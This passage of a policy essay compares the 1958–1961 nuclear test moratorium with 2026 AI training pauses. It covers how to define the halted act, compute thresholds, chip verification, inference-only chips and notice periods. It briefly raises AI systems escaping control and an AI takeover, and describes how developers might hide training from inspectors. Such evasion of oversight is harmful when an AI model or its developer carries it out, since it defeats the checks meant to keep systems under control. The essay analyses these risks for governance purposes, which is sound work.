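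The two governments have agreed on one modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. The hotline could help one side learn quickly that a dangerous system had escaped the other's control. Neither government has offered to stop or slow its own developers if the other does the same. A similar offer began the moratorium in August 1958.

### The pauses beside the moratorium

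The table below compares the cases. "Outsiders" are those who were free to continue the activity while the pause lasted.

| Pause | Parties | Declared scope | Expiry | Notice of resumption | Verification | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear moratorium, 1958–1961 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nuclear tests, without a definition | One year at first; later none | Promised only by the United States, with no period stated | Each side's own monitoring from abroad | France |
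| Open letter, 2023 (never carried out) | All AI laboratories | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None | Required, but with no method | None intended |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | RL on its latest models for release; its largest RL run | Two weeks; none for the largest run | None | None announced | All other developers |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | None | None; disclosed 22 days later | None announced | All other developers |
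| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | External hacking tests; higher-risk RL environments | None reported; lasted several weeks | None reported | None reported | All other developers |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | January 2027, unless extended | None reported | METR staff inside the company, with no announced role in the delay | All other developers |

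Every AI pause so far has been one company's decision about its own work. In the moratorium, rival states stopped testing, and two of them had tied their restraint to each other's conduct. Even the unilateral Soviet decree of March 1958 left the Soviet Union free to test if the others did. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make their pauses conditional on each other's conduct, so a competitor gained nothing by matching the pauses and could not end them by training a model of its own.

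The AI pauses also had a different purpose from the moratorium. OpenAI stopped mainly to repair its defences, and could start again once it thought they were sound. The governments of 1958 were waiting for a treaty, which none of them could complete alone, so their pause had no clear end point. This helps explain why the AI pauses lasted weeks and the moratorium lasted almost three years.

Anthropic's latest delay gives outsiders more access than the moratorium did. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had observers inside the other's laboratories, whereas METR's staff work inside Anthropic and may be able to see whether pretraining has begun. But they are there at the company's invitation and don't represent its competitors or a foreign government.

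None of these companies made a promise to a rival that it could then break. When the Soviet Union tested in November 1958, Eisenhower could declare that the Soviets had not met a published condition. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If OpenAI had resumed after three days, outsiders could have called the decision reckless, but they could hardly have shown that the company had broken its word.

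## Which lessons apply to a self-policed pause on AI training?

A developer that pauses AI training on its own can apply two lessons from 1958–1961 immediately, by defining what it is stopping and by saying when the pause will end and how much notice it will give before resuming. Rivals that want to pause together must also settle what they can observe of each other's work, how to watch for preparations to resume, and what to do if someone outside the pause keeps training. AI training is easier to notice than an underground nuclear test because it occupies a huge number of chips for months, but the tools for distinguishing it from ordinary use of those chips are still unfinished.

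### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology built by private companies, that software is hard to detect, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but thinks the comparison is still useful, because it provides concepts for thinking about strategic rivalry and because people can also learn from nuclear policies that failed or that could not work for AI.

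Her review describes studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors and early plans for international control of atomic energy, but none of the 1958–1961 moratorium. Most of the moratorium's lessons for AI are therefore inferred from the historical record. Recent work on AI agreements contains some of the same recommendations, but they were not derived from the moratorium.

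Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can launch weapons that kill millions within half an hour, she writes, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people may later misuse. She quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to such a release. She still thinks the analogy helps show the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, and she wants the US government to have more time to deal with threats from advanced AI.

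The comparison between the moratorium and a training pause is narrower than one between AI and nuclear weapons. Both halt development but let the parties keep what they already have. The three governments kept their weapons in 1958, and a developer that stops training can keep selling its models. Release still matters, however, because a pause on training does nothing about a model that outsiders have already copied.

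### Defining the halted act

None of the governments defined a nuclear test in 1958, so the United States was free to decide that experiments below one pound of nuclear yield did not count. Companies that pause AI training have similar freedom, since only they know exactly which models they mean by "most capable".

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a numerical definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. Their draft agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit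 is low, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

A fixed limit on training compute goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving even if the limit is below the size of today's usual runs. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, as Ruiloba Portilla (2026) discusses in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that authorities may need to be able to restrict the use of models and research on algorithms, as well as training.

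A lower limit gives others more time to react to someone who breaks it. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that existing models already speed up work on their successors, so the last stretch towards a dangerous model takes less time than earlier stretches. But a lower limit is also harder to enforce, because small runs are easier to hide.

The seismic threshold that the Geneva negotiators discussed in 1960 would have allowed larger tests in Nevada than at the main Soviet site. A limit on training compute could be just as unequal, since the side with better algorithms would train a better model with the same number of operations.

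This is a reason to review the number regularly, but a pause without any definition is worse. A developer should at least say which stage of training it has stopped, above what size, and what work it is continuing. It can do this without its rivals' cooperation, and until it does, nobody can tell whether it has kept its word.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors because it banned only explosions that each side could hope to detect from abroad. A training pause could also do without inspectors if rivals could recognise large training runs from outside.

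In some ways these training runs are far easier to notice than an underground explosion, which is over in an instant. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park. The chips are so expensive that buying them leaves sales and tax records. Scher and colleagues would also use power consumption data, whistleblower reports and national intelligence to find them.

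Identifying what the chips are doing is much harder. An inspector today can find a data centre and still not know whether its chips are training a new model or running inference (using a finished model to answer requests). The seismologists had a similar problem when they could not tell an explosion from an earthquake.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes what a convincing check would require. Inspectors could make the operator prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computing. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, erasing any half-trained model. Or they could recompute the chips' outputs to confirm that almost no hidden data, less than 0.01 percent, was leaving with them. According to the essay, any one of these would be enough, but its author knows of no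 prototype that meets the standard.

Until such tools exist, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to monitored chips. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much this rule would achieve. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. But about 260 chips, worth some $8 million, could reach 10²⁴ in three months. A government could hide 260 chips much more easily than the 100,000 behind Astra.

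Whether inspectors can police a halt therefore depends on how low the limit is. Fithian is optimistic because he is considering violations large enough to advance the frontier, which he thinks would be very hard to conceal. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs are too small to police. As algorithms improve, the runs that matter will shrink towards that point.

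Research on algorithms is even harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a developer that tries out forbidden ideas on a small secret cluster of chips, then uses them in training on larger, monitored clusters. Checks on the monitored chips might catch the use of those ideas in training, but they would not catch a developer that also did the training in secret.

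Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the early case for optimism. He found that the strongest monitoring system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had repeatedly missed secret facilities. He argued that, for AI training that relies on thousands of specialised chips, states could reduce the verification problems to ones that nuclear treaties had managed. This would first take substantial preparation. Engineers would need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and states would need to build a limited system early so that they could expand it quickly if they later chose to.

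Three years later these preparations are far from complete. Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools were still in development, and Washington and Beijing have agreed only on a hotline for AI incidents. Nobody has tested Baker's conclusion, though it may still be right.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes relying on American and Chinese inspectors instead of special chips. The inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with access to their messages, code and records of computing use, so they could check rules on research as well as training. The precedent is discouraging, because Moscow treated inspectors as spies. American companies are already reluctant to show their own evaluators everything and would presumably resist Chinese inspectors much more.

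Rivals without inspectors could still limit a halt to the largest training runs, where they would have a fair chance of noticing a breach. This part of the lesson from the 1963 treaty applies to AI, with the same drawback. The superpowers responded to the treaty by moving their tests underground, and developers would put more effort into research and smaller runs, so the halt would slow AI progress without stopping it. A company that pauses alone has an easier task because it can invite evaluators in, as Anthropic has done, and let them report publicly whether the training has stopped.

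### Watching preparations: the proposal for inference-only chips

The Soviet Union secretly prepared its 1961 tests while still keeping its promise not to test, and American officials could not think of a treaty clause to prevent such preparation. The slowest part of preparing to train AI is manufacturing the chips, which an October 2026 proposal targets.

In the working paper, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions propose a "hardwired pause". For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the new chips would restrict the operations this requires. Some might have the weights of a single approved model built into their circuits. Owners would phase out the older chips as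 the new ones arrived, and people could keep using existing models throughout.

The plan is plausible because so few companies can make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print these chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. In the paper's assessment, nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

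Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the proposal's authors, add in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that one of these machines travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, also wants to concentrate on chips. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he argues that a pause is possible if it targets them.

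Existing chips are the main weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. They also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists.

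A paused AI developer would need little preparation to resume training, because the chips that serve its customers could switch back at short notice. By contrast, Kennedy thought it impossible to keep nuclear test laboratories ready through a long pause. A rival could count the developer's chips to estimate how much training it could do, but could not learn from the count whether it intends to resume.

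Some opponents doubt that anyone can hold back chip production for long. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year of Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Fithian replies that China has come closer than anyone to a complete supply chain of its own but still needs foreign components. A phone chip is also far less capable than the hardware behind Astra. But ten years would give Chinese engineers a long time to catch up, and a state that expected to leave the agreement would have a strong reason to fund them.

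Monitoring preparations could therefore work better for AI than it would have for nuclear tests, if governments first find the chips already in use. But this lesson applies to states. Holliday told Nautilus that the plan is based on the assumption that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can be confident that the other has paused.

A single company can still disclose its preparations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and building more capable models, and that independent auditors check the figures. A company that claimed to have paused could then show that it had used its chips for other work.

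### When an outsider carries on

The Soviet pledge of 1959 did not say whether France counted as one of the "Western powers", and in 1961 Moscow used the French tests as an excuse to resume testing. Every AI pause so far has left other developers free to continue. They matter more than France did, because some are only months behind the developers that paused.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind, but argues that they depend heavily on following the leaders. They imitate American models, adopt techniques proven in American laboratories, and sometimes benefit from smuggled chips or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months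 behind. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink but probably not disappear.

These estimates suggest that a short American pause could survive without Chinese participation, though a long one probably could not. Finke would let a state withdraw from a pause after extraordinary events. The event he has in mind is that a country outside the agreement, which had been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, because governments have used such clauses in controversial ways. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members do not recognise the withdrawal.

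A written trigger also gives an excuse to a party that already wants to leave, so the trigger should be large and measurable. Possession of enough chips for a training run at the limit would be a better trigger than "progress by competitors", and the parties could agree to consult before anyone acted on it. These suggestions are inferences from the 1961 dispute and Finke's scenario. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, the company alone decides whether its lead over competitors is significant enough to pause.

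### How much notice is enough?

In 1961 the Soviet Union announced its return to testing less than two days before the first explosion, and the United States had promised notice without saying how much. Finke proposes an AI agreement that would require four months' notice from a state that withdrew early. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not accept the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

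Finke derives the four-month notice period from the time it would take an outsider that already has the chips to build a data centre. The fastest planned schedule for a data centre that draws about a gigawatt is 12 months, but the fastest frontier facility so far took only about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train by the time the outsider finished, even if the outsider matched the fastest build. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

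Finke's calculation protects the state that withdraws. In 1961 the problem was that the other side had no time to respond. Let *N* be the period of notice and *R* the time the others need before they can do the same thing. They are then exposed for

*R* − *N*,

or not at all if *N* is at least as long as *R*. The table applies this to the events of 1961 and to Finke's notice period. The AI rows measure the time until a rival can begin training.

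| Case | Notice (*N*) | Time to reply in kind (*R*) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, American underground test | Under 2 days | About 16 days | 14 days |
| 1961, American atmospheric test | Under 2 days | About 238 days | 236 days |
| The same, with four months' notice and preparations begun at once | 122 days | 174 days | 52 days |
| AI, rival still has a working data centre and training chips | 4 months | Days or weeks (assumed) | None |
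| AI, rival builds a data centre at the fastest speed so far | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| AI, rival builds at the fastest planned speed for a gigawatt | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |

The third row assumes that Kennedy would have ordered preparations on the day of the Soviet announcement and they would have taken as long as they did in reality. Four months' notice would then have cut the American delay in resuming atmospheric tests from almost eight months to less than two. For AI, the same notice is ample if the rival has kept its data centres, but far too short if it has to build one. In the worst case, the rival would start training eight months late, which is more than the current American lead over China.

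A withdrawing state cannot produce a new model as soon as its notice expires. If its training run took as long as Astra's, the model would appear eight to ten months after the announcement, leaving more time for diplomacy than there was in 1961. But the rival's run would take just as long, so the rival's delay would stay the same.

The hardwired pause would raise *R* for everyone. A country that had replaced its training chips would have to start making them again before it could fill a data centre, and that might take much longer than a year. The state that withdrew would face the same delay, unless it had hidden some old chips or restarted production in secret.

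The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the other members need to respond, but no longer than an outsider needs to catch up. If an outsider can catch up in four months and the members need 12 to respond, no notice period meets both conditions. Members could avoid this conflict by keeping some data centres and training chips in working order under inspection, but the pause would then be easier to break because everyone would be ready to resume.

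Requiring notice also does nothing to stop a government willing to break its promise. An expiry date has a different weakness. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of training. The three governments did something similar in 1958, when they carried out as many tests as they could before the pause began.

Even so, a company has little reason not to promise notice before ending a pause. If OpenAI had promised even a week's notice before ending its September pause, evaluators and officials could have asked whether the repairs were good enough while the pause was still in effect.

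### Is a temporary pause worth having?

Some opponents of a halt think it mainly moves the danger elsewhere. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company had to switch them off for everyone, and it noted that rival systems had the same vulnerability. The objection is fair when one company halts, but much weaker when its rivals pause too.

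Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are undecided whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They would first specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other could reach an agreement if they needed one.

Supporters of a short pause value the extra time it would give. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models until better rules are ready, and says the government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing for inference. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on the computing companies devote to more capable models, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They say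 this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

The moratorium modestly supports this argument. It mostly delayed tests, but Los Alamos designers used the time to find safety faults in American weapons, and seismologists began research that later made underground tests easier to identify. An AI pause might be worthwhile for similar reasons if companies and governments had work ready to do, such as testing existing models or finishing tools for inspecting chips.

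They may not get to choose the timing. In Liron Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly accident to push the American and Chinese leaders into a hurried deal instead, and says the United States could not currently confirm that China had stopped. Such a deal would be another uninspected moratorium. Baker's advice to build a limited monitoring system in advance was meant for this kind of situation, where leaders are willing to make a deal before inspectors are ready to verify it.
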